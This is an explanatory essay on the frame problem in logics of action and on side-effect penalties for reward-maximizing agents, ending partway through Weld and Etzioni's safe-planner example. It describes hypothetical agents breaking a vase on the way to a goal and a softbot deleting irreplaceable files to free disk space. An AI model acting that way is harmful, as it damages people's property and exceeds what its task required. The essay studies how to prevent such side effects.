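# The Law of Inertia in Logics of Action and Side-Effect Penalties for AI Agents

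## Background: describing actions and rewarding agents

A logic of action is a formal language for stating what actions do, so that a program can deduce the results of a course of action. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built such logics since the 1960s. These logics typically rely on the commonsense law of inertia, the default assumption that an action leaves a thing as it was unless there is reason to think otherwise. Side-effect penalties come from later work on agents that learn or plan by maximizing a numerical reward. Such a penalty lowers an agent's reward when it changes parts of the world that it had no reason to change for its task. Both ideas concern what stays the same while an agent acts, and several papers on side effects refer to the older literature.

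### A robot, a door, a rug and a vase

A robot stands at one end of a room, with a closed door at the other end and a rug in between. A vase stands sometimes on the bare floor and sometimes on the rug. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar room, in which Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way.

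A state is a complete description of the room at one instant. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) used "situation" to mean the state of the entire universe. Nobody could write out a whole situation, so in practice one states only some facts about it. A fluent is a property that can differ between situations. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, such as true or false. Six fluents are enough to describe the room: where the robot is, whether the door is open, where the rug is, where the vase is, whether the vase is intact, and what colour it is.

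An action takes the world from one state to another. The robot's five actions are walking, opening the door, pulling the rug, moving the vase and painting the vase. McCarthy and Hayes wrote result(p, σ, s) for the situation that results when agent p carries out action σ in situation s. In this notation, a law about opening doors is that if the robot is at the door in s, then the door is open in result(robot, open-door, s). A program with enough such laws can search for a plan by searching for a proof that the plan's result has the desired property.

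### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove that a person who looks up a number in the phone book and then dials it will end up in conversation with the person at the other end. Their premises stated that the caller had a telephone and that the other person was at home. The proof failed because nothing in the premises established that these facts would still be true after the caller had consulted the phone book. They completed the proof by adding to the law about looking up numbers that both facts remain true afterward, and conceded that such additions were "quite ad hoc".

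Painting and moving make a simpler case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* works through. Take the vase as the object and write down one effect for each action:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

The vase is red and stands on the floor. The robot paints it blue and then moves it onto the rug. Anyone would conclude that the vase is now blue and on the rug, but only its position follows deductively from these two statements about the robot's actions. The first guarantees that the vase is blue when the painting ends, but not after the move, and the second is only about position. A history in which the vase turns green as the robot lifts it is absurd, but it contradicts neither statement, and a conclusion follows deductively only if it holds in every history that the premises allow.

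The gap also arises when no one handles the object. In an example from Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Alice is in a room and Bob walks in. A law stating that whoever enters a room is in it afterwards implies that Bob is in the room, but not that Alice is still there.

The obvious remedy is to state the missing facts. A frame axiom is a statement that a particular action leaves a particular fluent alone. The example needs two:

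- If the colour of x is c before Move(x, p), it is still c afterwards.
- If the position of x is p before Paint(x, c), it is still p afterwards.

The proof now succeeds. Painting makes the vase blue, by the first frame axiom it stays blue when it is moved, and the move puts it on the rug.

The difficulty is the number of these axioms. McCarthy and Hayes estimated that *n* actions and *m* fluents might require *mn* of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the number at almost M times N for M actions and N properties, falling short of the full product because each action changes something. In the room, five actions and six fluents make thirty pairs. In five of those pairs the action itself sets the fluent's new value, as painting does with colour. Each of the other twenty-five needs a frame axiom, and two of these axioms also need a condition. Walking leaves the vase in one piece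 if the vase is not in the way, and pulling the rug leaves the vase where it was if the vase is not standing on the rug. Adding a lamp to the room would require five more axioms, one for each action, stating that the action does not switch the lamp on or off. With a thousand kinds of action and a thousand properties, the total comes close to a million.

The frame problem, in its original technical sense, is how to state what actions change without also listing everything they leave unchanged. Philosophers later gave the name to wider puzzles about relevance and belief. In *The Frame Problem Today*, a workshop draft, McCarthy (1987) thought it unreasonable and even infeasible to write the full list for a general database of common sense. He also argued from human performance that there ought to be a way of doing without these facts, since people are not conscious of large numbers of them and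 leave them out when they describe an action to somebody else. He explained that the name comes from the coordinate frames of geometry and suggested that "persistence problem" might have been a better one.

The 1969 paper had already suggested the geometrical idea as a possible solution. One would attach a group of fluents to a "frame" and describe an action by listing the fluents it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". The law of inertia makes that presumption a general rule that a fluent keeps its value unless there is evidence that it changed. The rule is easy to state in English, but researchers were still working well into the 1990s on how to express it in a logic without licensing wrong conclusions.

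### What a reward leaves out

Work on side effects usually begins from a different description of the world, the Markov decision process. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it as a tuple (S, A, r, p, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- p(s′ | s, a) is the transition function, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" means.
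- r(s, a) is the reward function. It returns a number for taking action a in state s.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent must find the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The set A also contains a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The rest of the world can still change during a no-op, so the next state may differ from the last.

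Shah and colleagues use a version with a fixed number of steps and a reward that depends only on the state, r(s; θ) = θᵀf(s). Here f(s) is a list of features of the state, such as the number of broken vases, and θ holds one weight for each feature, so the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

In this form, a feature that the designer forgets has a weight of 0. If "the robot is at the door" has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0, two states that differ only in whether the vase is whole earn the same reward. This happens even if the designer never decided that the vase was worthless.

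Suppose the straight line to the door takes four steps and runs through the vase, while the detour takes six. Let γ be 0.9, and let the task end with a single reward of 1 on arrival, so that arriving after *n* steps is worth 0.9ⁿ. The straight line is worth about 0.66 and the detour about 0.53, so the best policy breaks the vase. Even a much smaller saving would give the same result, because the reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase. If the two routes were equally long, the robot might take either.

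In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made this one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may, as they put it, "implicitly express indifference" about the others. In their view, a better objective would be to do the task within common-sense limits on disturbing the surroundings.

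The designer's list of penalties, like the logician's list of frame axioms, grows with the number of things in the room. People do without either list when they talk to one another. Someone asking a colleague to carry a box across an office, for example, doesn't mention the sockets.

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its stated goal did not require. This definition does not depend on whether the change can be undone. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking the vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so that damage is part of the task.

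Side effects do not have to be bad, either. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021) use "negative" only for undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. One of their cases is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. By contrast, in one of Shah and colleagues' test worlds, a toy train stops after ten steps unless somebody gives it a new battery. The robot's specified reward is only for being at a door, so changing the battery is a side effect on any literal reading of that reward, but the human wants it done. Amodei and colleagues allow for such cases, remarking that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

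### Two readings of "nothing else changes"

A fluent left out of the effect statements has an undetermined value after an action (the vase might be blue or green), whereas a fluent left out of the reward function contributes exactly zero reward. In a Markov decision process, the transition function already gives the probability of every next state, including states in which the vase is broken. Somebody still has to write that function or have the agent learn it, and the frame problem can return at that point. However, even a perfect solution to the frame problem would not protect the vase, because a robot with an accurate transition function would correctly predict the breakage but receive no penalty for it.

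The papers on side effects discuss the connection to the frame problem only briefly. Amodei and colleagues write in a footnote that the matter "seems related to the frame problem", and offer this as an intuition. Krakovna and colleagues give the connection one sentence in their introduction. Shah and colleagues come closest to making an argument. They start from the need to specify what stays the same, and note that the same need arises in formal verification, where one must state the many quantities that a program does not change. They then draw the analogy that a reward is likely to specify the task and omit what the agent should not do. They call these omitted parts the "frame properties" of the reward. The analogy is sound in that a specification covering only the intended change is incomplete in all three settings, but it does not determine what else the specification should include.

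The sentence "the robot goes to the door and nothing else changes" can be read as a prediction or as a demand on the robot. If the vase breaks, the prediction was false, and anyone who believed it should revise that belief. The demand still applies, and the robot's conduct needs correcting. The law of inertia treats the sentence as a prediction, to be assumed in the absence of contrary evidence. A side-effect penalty treats it as a demand and lowers the robot's reward when something else changes. The telephone example came forty-seven years before the box and the vase. Did the work on prediction in those years contribute to the later work on the demand, or do the two share little more than wording?

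## Inertia as an assumption about what will happen

One early answer to the frame problem put the assumption of no change in the program that updated the robot's records rather than in the logic. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described such a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Other researchers wanted the assumption in the logic, where a program could reason with it, and this proved much harder.

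### The STRIPS update rule

STRIPS keeps a world model, a set of formulas that describe the present state, such as "the robot is at a" and "box B is at a". It searches for a sequence of operators that turns the initial model into one from which the goal follows. An operator is the program's description of an action, and its precondition is a formula that must follow from the current model before the operator applies. In the journal version of the paper, also called *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) describe an operator's effects with two lists. The delete list holds formulas that might no longer be true after the action. The add list holds formulas that might not have been true before it but are true now. If M is the old model, the new one is

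M′ = (M − delete list) ∪ add list.

Their operator for pushing an object k from place m to place n looks like this:

- Precondition: the robot is at m, and k is at m.
- Delete list: the robot is at m; k is at m.
- Add list: the robot is at n; k is at n.

Suppose the robot and a box are at the near end of the room and the vase is on the rug. When the program applies the operator for pushing the box to the door, it deletes the old positions of the robot and the box and adds the new ones. "The vase is on the rug" stays in the model because no step deleted it, so nobody has to write an axiom that pushing the box doesn't move the vase.

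Nilsson and Fikes were reacting to a program by Green that expressed the results of actions as axioms and found plans by proving theorems. Green's program needed a special axiom for every relation that an action did not change. Each time the robot moved, the program might also have to prove again that a box was still in the same place. STRIPS uses its theorem prover only within a single world model, to check whether a precondition or a goal holds. An ordinary program outside the logic produces the next model from the current one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most symbolic AI programs have used some variant of this approach, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy.

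When the program deletes a formula, it stops treating the formula as true but does not treat it as false. Nilsson and Fikes accepted that their rules would sometimes delete more than necessary, because they wanted to guarantee that a consistent model would stay consistent. For example, the operator for moving the robot deletes any formula about the direction the robot is facing. When the program derives a formula from others, it must record which ones it used, so that it can delete the derived formula if any of them changes. If it works out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, it must delete that conclusion when either box moves.

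The rule gives correct results only if the lists are correct. If the box flattens the vase on its way to the door and the delete list does not mention vases, "the vase is whole" remains in the model, and the model is wrong. The program also has no formula for the presumption that produced this error, so it cannot work out when the presumption is likely to fail.

### Rules with exceptions that nobody has listed

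Suppose we write the presumption in classical logic, with an axiom that moving a thing never changes its colour. The robot then moves the red vase into a pot of blue paint, an exception that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses. If we add an axiom that putting a thing in paint gives it the paint's colour, the theory implies that the vase is both red and blue. This is a contradiction, from which any statement follows in classical logic.

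The author could instead write the exception into the rule, so that moving a thing does not change its colour unless it lands in paint. But then we can't conclude anything about the vase's colour without first proving that it did not land in paint. Each further exception, such as a bonfire, requires another change to the rule and another proof.

The obstacle is that classical logic is monotonic: if a formula p follows from a set of premises S, it also follows from S together with any further premise r (Gryz, 2013, *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*). Learning more can therefore never remove a conclusion. In everyday reasoning it can, as *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) shows with the example of a student who meets an adviser on Thursdays. The student expects a meeting next Thursday, but stops expecting it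 on hearing that the adviser will be out of town.

In 1980 Raymond Reiter published a logic with rules of this kind, called defaults. His frame default, in the notation used so far, is:

If a fact f holds in situation s, and it is consistent to assume that f holds in result(a, s), the situation that results from doing action a in s, then we conclude that f holds in result(a, s).

This single schema replaces all the frame axioms. "Consistent" is difficult to define here because the assumption must not contradict anything derivable from the theory, and what is derivable depends partly on the defaults themselves. Reiter dealt with this circularity by guessing a set of sentences E, then deriving everything that follows from the axioms using only the defaults whose assumptions are consistent with E. If the result is E again, E is an extension of the theory, meaning a coherent set of beliefs that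 the theory permits.

A theory can have more than one extension. The standard example has two defaults, that Quakers are normally pacifists and that Republicans normally are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so he is a pacifist in one extension and not in another. Hanks and McDermott adopt a cautious definition of inference, on which a sentence follows only if it belongs to every extension, so nothing follows about Nixon's pacifism. That seems right here, since the two defaults conflict.

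### Minimizing abnormal changes

John McCarthy proposed a different method, circumscription. He introduced a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", and one general axiom of persistence:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))

Here Ab(f, e, s) means that when event e happens in situation s, it causes fluent f to stop holding. In words, a fact that holds before an event still holds afterward unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. Moving the vase into the paint pot is abnormal with respect to the vase being red.

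The axiom alone is not enough to conclude that the vase is still red after the robot opens the door. One must also show that opening the door is not abnormal with respect to the vase's being red. If each such statement needs its own axiom, these axioms are just the frame axioms in another form. Circumscription makes it possible to derive the statements without separate axioms, by assuming that there is no more abnormality than the existing axioms require.

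In logic, a model is a complete way things could be in which every axiom is true. Each model has its own set of abnormal triples (f, e, s). A model is minimal if no other model's set of abnormal triples is a proper subset of its own. A minimal model can therefore have more abnormal triples than another model. A conclusion follows from the circumscribed theory if it is true in every minimal model.

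McCarthy tried this on a world of blocks that could be moved and painted, hoping to show that moving a block leaves its colour and the other blocks unchanged. Lifschitz reports that the theory had minimal models in which this was false. A simpler example, without blocks, made the defect famous.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott worked at Yale, and the victim in their example later acquired the name Fred. They revised the paper for a journal as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). The example has four axioms:

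- Start: Fred is alive in situation S0.
- Loading: after a load event, the gun is loaded.
- Shooting: if the gun is loaded in s, then a shoot event in s is abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive, and Fred is dead afterwards.
- Persistence: McCarthy's axiom above, for every fact, event and situation.

Somebody loads the gun, waits for a while, and then shoots at Fred. These events lead to S1, S2 and S3 respectively. There is no axiom for any effect of waiting, so whatever was true before the wait should still be true after it. Readers expect Fred to be dead in S3.

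Without circumscription, the axioms imply very little. They imply that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1, but not that the gun is still loaded after the wait. Circumscription was supposed to supply such missing conclusions.

We can build the history everyone expects by starting at S0 and moving forward, assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens unless an axiom forces it. No axiom makes loading a gun abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive, so Fred is alive in S1, where the gun is loaded. No axiom makes waiting abnormal with respect to anything, so in S2 Fred is still alive and the gun is still loaded. The shooting axiom then forces an abnormality, and Fred is dead in S3.

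Another history starts from the assumption that the shot is not abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive. By the contrapositive of the shooting axiom, the gun is not loaded in S2. It was loaded in S1, because somebody had just loaded it. By the contrapositive of the persistence axiom, the wait must then have been abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. Nothing else abnormal has to happen, so Fred is alive throughout.

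| Situation | Event leading to it | Fred dies | The gun unloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | none | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| S1 | load | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S2 | wait | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| S3 | shoot | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Abnormal triple | | (alive, shoot, S2) | (loaded, wait, S1) |

Both histories satisfy all four axioms, and both are minimal. In any model, either the gun is loaded in S2 and the shot is abnormal, or it is not loaded and the wait is abnormal, so every model contains at least one abnormal triple. Each of these two histories contains exactly one, so no model's set of abnormal triples is a proper subset of either history's. Counting abnormalities instead of comparing sets would not favor either history, since each has one.

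Circumscription leaves open whether Fred survives, rather than falsely concluding that he does. Only what is true in both histories follows: Fred is alive through S2, the gun is loaded in S1, and Fred is either alive or dead in S3.

Hanks and McDermott showed that the problem also arises without circumscription. They replaced circumscription with a default in Reiter's logic, "assume that a triple is not abnormal if that is consistent", and obtained two extensions that match the two histories. McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic gave the same result, and so did a different way of representing time. This surprised them because their theory, unlike the one about Nixon, has only one default. The conflict is between two uses of that default, since assuming that either the wait or the shot is normal makes the other abnormal.

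### Preferring late changes

People reject the history in which the gun unloads, because that history explains an earlier event by a later one. In that history, the gun unloads during the wait only because Fred later survives the shot. Set inclusion ignores the order of events, so it cannot rule out the history on these grounds.

Yoav Shoham responded by building the order of time into the choice of models. He preferred "chronologically minimal" models, in which abnormality occurs as late as possible. In the shooting example, this means comparing the two histories from the beginning until their abnormalities differ. They match at the loading and first differ at the wait, where the history in which the gun unloads has an abnormality and the other has none. The history with the abnormality is discarded, leaving only the one in which Fred dies. Hanks and McDermott describe Shoham's logic as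 minimizing what is known about each situation rather than what is true in it, and note his proof that a restricted class of theories has a unique chronologically minimal model.

They also pointed out that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to suppose that the gun was no longer loaded, but the chronological preference keeps it loaded indefinitely. Another difficulty arises if there are two waits before the shot and a witness sees Fred alive afterwards. The gun must have become unloaded at some point, and the preference for late changes places this in the second wait, although nothing in the story supports the second wait over the first.

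Hanks and McDermott had a more general complaint about such repairs. Lifschitz had devised a version of circumscription that minimizes abnormality one triple at a time, in an order chosen by whoever writes the theory, and it could express a preference for late changes. But the reasons for choosing that order came from thinking about time and causes, not from the logic. Hanks and McDermott wrote, "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion." This is a fair criticism of the original hope that one all-purpose operation would capture common sense. It is a weaker objection to the practical aim of predicting what actions do, which only requires a criterion that suits actions.

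### Successor state axioms

Other researchers gave up minimization and instead specified what could have caused a given change. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, by Lenhart Schubert, credits the approach to Andrew Haas and gives an axiom of this form: if the robot was holding an object before an action and is not holding it afterwards, then the action was putting that object down. It follows that every other action leaves the object in the robot's grip, so this one axiom replaces a long list of axioms about actions that do not cause the change.

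Reiter turned this into a general recipe in 1991. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, work through it for a fluent that suits the vase example, Broken(x, s), which is true when object x is broken in situation s. They start with three effects: dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb exploding next to an object breaks it, and repairing an object makes it unbroken.

The recipe first gathers all the ways of making the fluent true into one condition, P(x, a, s), and all the ways of making it false into another, N(x, a, s). Here P is the condition that a is a dropping of x and x is fragile, or that a is the explosion of a bomb next to x. N is the condition that a is a repair of x. The known effects then come to two statements:

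- P(x, a, s) → Broken(x, result(a, s))
- N(x, a, s) → ¬Broken(x, result(a, s))

Next comes the completeness assumption, on which everything else depends. It is the assumption that P and N cover all the conditions under which any action changes the fluent. Written as formulas, it gives two more statements, known as explanation closure axioms:

- If x was not broken in s but is broken in result(a, s), then P(x, a, s).
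- If x was broken in s but is not broken in result(a, s), then N(x, a, s).

These are frame axioms in disguise. Turned around, they imply that if x was whole and a does not meet condition P, then x is still whole. Reiter also assumed that no action meets P and N at once, and that different action names stand for different actions. Given all this, the four statements are together equivalent to a single one, the successor state axiom:

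Broken(x, result(a, s)) ↔ P(x, a, s) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

A fluent holds after an action if and only if the action made it hold, or it held already and the action did not end it. The law of inertia is the part after the "or". For the vase, with v as its name, the axiom in full is:

Broken(v, result(a, s)) ↔
∃r (a = drop(r, v) ∧ Fragile(v))
∨ ∃b (a = explode(b) ∧ NextTo(b, v, s))
∨ (Broken(v, s) ∧ ¬∃r (a = repair(r, v)))

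Suppose the vase is whole and the robot paints it. Painting is neither a drop nor an explosion, and the vase was not already broken, so every line on the right is false and the vase is still whole. The axiom holds for any action a, so it implies that actions it does not mention do not change whether the vase is broken. Brachman and Levesque include electing a new Prime Minister of Canada in their list of things that leave an object's colour unchanged.

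The room with five actions and six fluents needed twenty-five frame axioms. It now needs six successor state axioms, one for each fluent, and five axioms stating when each action is possible, along with the assumption about names. Adding a lamp that none of the five actions affects requires one new axiom instead of five: the lamp is lit after an action if and only if it was lit before. The length of each successor state axiom depends on how many actions affect its fluent. Usually few do, so the axioms stay manageable.

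The shooting problem also disappears. Nothing in the story unloads the gun, so the axiom for the gun is that it is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it or it was already loaded. Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. The gun is loaded in S1 and still loaded in S2, so Fred is not alive in S3. A gun that unloads during the wait would contradict the first axiom, so no model includes that outcome and no choice between models remains.

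All of this is ordinary classical logic, but conclusions may still need to be withdrawn. The axiom for the vase has no clause about walking, so it implies that a vase standing in the robot's path is still whole after the robot walks along that path. To correct this, the theory needs another way for the vase to break, namely that a is a walk and v is in the way. Adding this as a further premise would contradict the old axiom, so whoever maintains the theory must go back to the list of effects and generate a new axiom to replace the old one. Default logic carries out such revisions within the logic itself.

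*Explanation Closure, Action Closure* calls the completeness assumption the Generalized Completeness Assumption, and describes Reiter's method as one for cases where the known effects cover every way the changes of interest can happen. In Brachman and Levesque's version, every change results from a named action with a definite outcome, which excludes exogenous events such as a draught blowing the vase over.

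### In what sense the problem is solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved" and no longer a serious obstacle for logic-based research. It cites Murray Shanahan's *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997), Reiter's *Knowledge in Action* (2001) and a 2015 article by Lifschitz.

Lifschitz describes how researchers returned to Reiter's original default after the shooting problem. Hanks and McDermott had tested a default that minimizes abnormality, not the frame default itself. In 1987 other researchers noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog behave much like Reiter's defaults, since Prolog treats "not p" as established when an attempt to prove p fails. Later programs called answer set solvers could compute the sets of beliefs that such rules permit. Given the story of Alice and Bob and two frame defaults, one for being in the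 room and one for being outside it, a solver returns a single answer, with both people in the room.

In this style of programming, the programmer writes an effect as a one-way rule, such as "from 'the gun is loaded and somebody shoots', derive 'Fred is not alive'". The history in which the gun unloads depends on using the shooting axiom backwards, to infer from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded. Classical logic allows that inference when the axiom is an implication, but a one-way rule blocks it. No rule then supports the claim that the gun is unloaded in S2, so the frame default keeps it loaded and Fred dies.

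By 2001 the frame default was part of a working system, the RCS Advisor, which checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre when several parts of its control system had failed. Under one of its rules, a wire keeps its signal from one moment to the next unless the program can derive that it does not. Its designers preferred the default to explanation closure because flipping a switch had indirect effects throughout the system, which are awkward to collect into a list of causes.

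Other judgements are less favourable. Gryz holds that none of the attempts to rescue the solution from the shooting problem fully succeeded, and quotes Leora Morgenstern's 1996 verdict that every solution had failed in at least one respect. That verdict predates the books by Shanahan and Reiter, but the difficulties Gryz lists, including simultaneous actions, uncertain effects and continuous change, are the same ones the encyclopedia says a full solution must handle. The two assessments differ mostly in their standards for a solution. If somebody can write down all the ways in which each fluent changes, several sound and compact methods can derive what stays the same, but no method supplies that list.

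A compact description can also be slow to use. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that successor state axioms solve the representational frame problem but not the inferential one. To prove that the vase is still blue after a hundred actions in other rooms, a program has to apply the colour axiom once for each action. Green's program had a similar burden. STRIPS avoids it by leaving untouched formulas where they are, and Thielscher's remedy was a set of axioms that describe the update from one whole state to the next. Researchers are still extending Reiter's axioms. In the recent *Reasoning about Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains*, the fluent concerns what an agent knows, and an agent may know less after acting than before.

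### A belief open to correction

All these versions of inertia are assumptions about what will happen. If a vase was whole a minute ago, that is a reason to believe it is whole now, but seeing it broken on the floor would defeat that reason. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. According to *Defeasible Reasoning*, they were already studying it in the 1950s and 1960s, and AI researchers, unaware of that work, rediscovered it in the early 1980s while trying to solve the frame problem. The standard example from philosophy is about perception. If a thing looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red, but a red lamp nearby would undermine that reason.

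The shooting story shows how evidence corrects a belief based on inertia. If we add the observation that Fred is alive in S3, and the rule that nobody is both alive and dead, circumscription rules out the history in which Fred dies. The only minimal model left is the one in which the gun unloads during the wait, and this is now the sensible thing to believe. With successor state axioms, the same observation contradicts the theory, which shows that the list of causes was incomplete.

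The reasons for the presumption are also factual. People rely on it because most things do not change when somebody acts, although Jerry Fodor objected that this depends on which properties one counts. The presumption should be weaker where things tend to change, as with a gun that has lain in a drawer for years. If vases in a house regularly changed colour when moved, a robot there should stop assuming that a vase will keep its colour.

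In these logics, inertia is an assumption about what will happen, not a wish that things stay as they are. Hanks and McDermott criticized the logics for failing to rule out the history in which Fred lives, and so failing to establish that he dies. The word "minimize" can mislead here, because circumscription compares different accounts of the same three events and keeps those with the least unexplained change. It does not compare shooting with not shooting. An agent deciding whether to shoot would need a goal as well as a theory of what shooting does.

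A STRIPS goal that specifies only the robot's position protects the vase no better than the reward for reaching the door did. If an operator has "the vase is whole" on its delete list and "the vase is broken" on its add list, the program predicts the breakage but may still return a plan that includes this operator.

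## Inertia as a rule the agent must obey

To protect the vase, someone has to require that it stay whole. Similarly, when programmers specify what a procedure should do, they usually want it to leave everything else alone, and they have to require that too.

### Frame conditions in software

A procedure's specification commonly consists of a precondition, which must be true when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. If a procedure deposits money in account *a*, its postcondition is that the new balance of *a* equals the old balance plus the deposit. A program that makes the deposit and also empties every other account satisfies this specification. To rule out such a program, the specification needs a frame condition, a requirement that the other accounts stay unchanged.

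In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter gave examples of specifications that become long, cumbersome and hard to change for this reason. They attributed the trouble to having no way to say that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)", and related it to the frame problem. The trouble is worst in object-oriented programs, where one type of object inherits procedures from another. For example, if a programmer derives a new type of account with an overdraft limit, every inherited procedure needs another line stating that it does not change the limit. Reiter is the same researcher who proposed the frame default and the successor state axioms. The three published a journal version, *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, in 1995.

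Explanation closure axioms, on which Reiter based his successor state axioms, have a different meaning in a specification than in a description. One for the bank might be that an account's balance changes only when the procedure is a deposit to that account or a withdrawal from it. If this describes a running bank and a balance changes for some other reason, the axiom is false, and whoever maintains the theory must add the missing cause. But if it specifies a program that nobody has written yet, the programmer must make the program satisfy it, and any other change to a balance is a bug to fix in the code.

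Some verification tools let the programmer state the exceptions instead of the frame conditions. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a procedure can carry a "modifies" clause that lists the objects it may change. The verifier rejects the procedure if its code might write to any other existing object. The clause obliges the procedure's author to leave those other objects unchanged, and callers can safely assume this without reading the code because the verifier has proved it. A robot that assumes its surroundings stay unchanged has no comparable proof.

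In *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, Meyer (2015) still counted framing among the most vexing open problems of verification. His method infers frame conditions from each procedure's postcondition, so the programmer does not have to write them, and checks them against the changes it computes separately from the code. The deposit's postcondition mentions only the balance of *a*, so code that changed another account would fail the check. Omitting a property from the postcondition therefore forbids changing it, whereas omitting it from a reward function leaves the agent free to change it.

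### Weld and Etzioni's safe and tidy planner

Weld and Etzioni (1994) imposed requirements of this kind on an agent that chooses its own actions in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their scenarios, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a "softbot", or software robot, is told to bring disk usage below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up.

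Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function that ranks states of the world. The agent would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. They settled for constraints, which can express less but are easier to add to an ordinary planning program.

Their main constraint, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make the sentence C false. Let W₀ be the description of the initial state and Wⱼ the description after the j-th of n actions. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ of particular objects for the variables in C,

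if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means "implies". Any instance of C that is true at the start must therefore still be true after each step. The agent need not correct violations that existed at the start. In their example, C requires all of a user's files to be protected from other readers. If others can already read one file, the agent may leave it that way, but it may not expose another.

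The constraints only preserve what is already true, so an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. This means that no set of them can be contradictory. Constraints that require a condition to hold over some period can contradict each other, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of them is consistent.

Weld and Etzioni remark that dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) is a legal constraint, and that it forbids the agent to change the truth value of any instance of P. This does not follow from the definition as they wrote it. A contradiction is never true in the initial state, so the "if" part always fails and every plan passes. The slip is in the notation, and two separate constraints have the intended effect:

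- dont-disturb(P(x)): whatever has property P at the start must keep it.
- dont-disturb(¬P(x)): whatever lacks P at the start must go on lacking it.

If P(x) means "x is red", a pair of dont-disturb constraints on P(x) and its negation forbids the robot to repaint a red vase or to paint another vase red. With such a pair for every fluent in the room, the law of inertia becomes a command to change nothing. This command is stricter than the default in Reiter's logic, where the statement that painting makes the vase blue overrides the presumption that it stays red. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb constraints above orders, so an order to paint the vase does not override a constraint on its colour. A robot under the full set of pairs would have to refuse every task that changes anything, including its own position, so somebody has to choose which fluents to protect.

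#### Four repairs and a threatened file

Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out the conditions under which the effect would violate it. If the effect makes P false and the constraint protects "P or Q", there is a violation only when Q is false. Whenever a violation is possible, the planner must choose one of four repairs:

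- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner may add the action. The robot does no new damage by knocking over a vase that was broken when it arrived.
- **Confront.** Some actions have the harmful effect only under a certain condition, and the planner can commit itself to making that condition false. If pulling the rug breaks the vase only when the vase stands on it, the robot can lift the vase off first.
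- **Evade.** If the constraint protects "P or Q" and the action destroys P, the planner can make sure that Q is true afterwards.
- **Refuse.** Failing these, the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The softbot's constraint is dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)), which means that anything that is a file now must either remain a file or be on a backup tape. To free disk space, the planner considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes a document. Since paper.tex would then no longer be a file, the command violates the constraint unless paper.tex is on tape.

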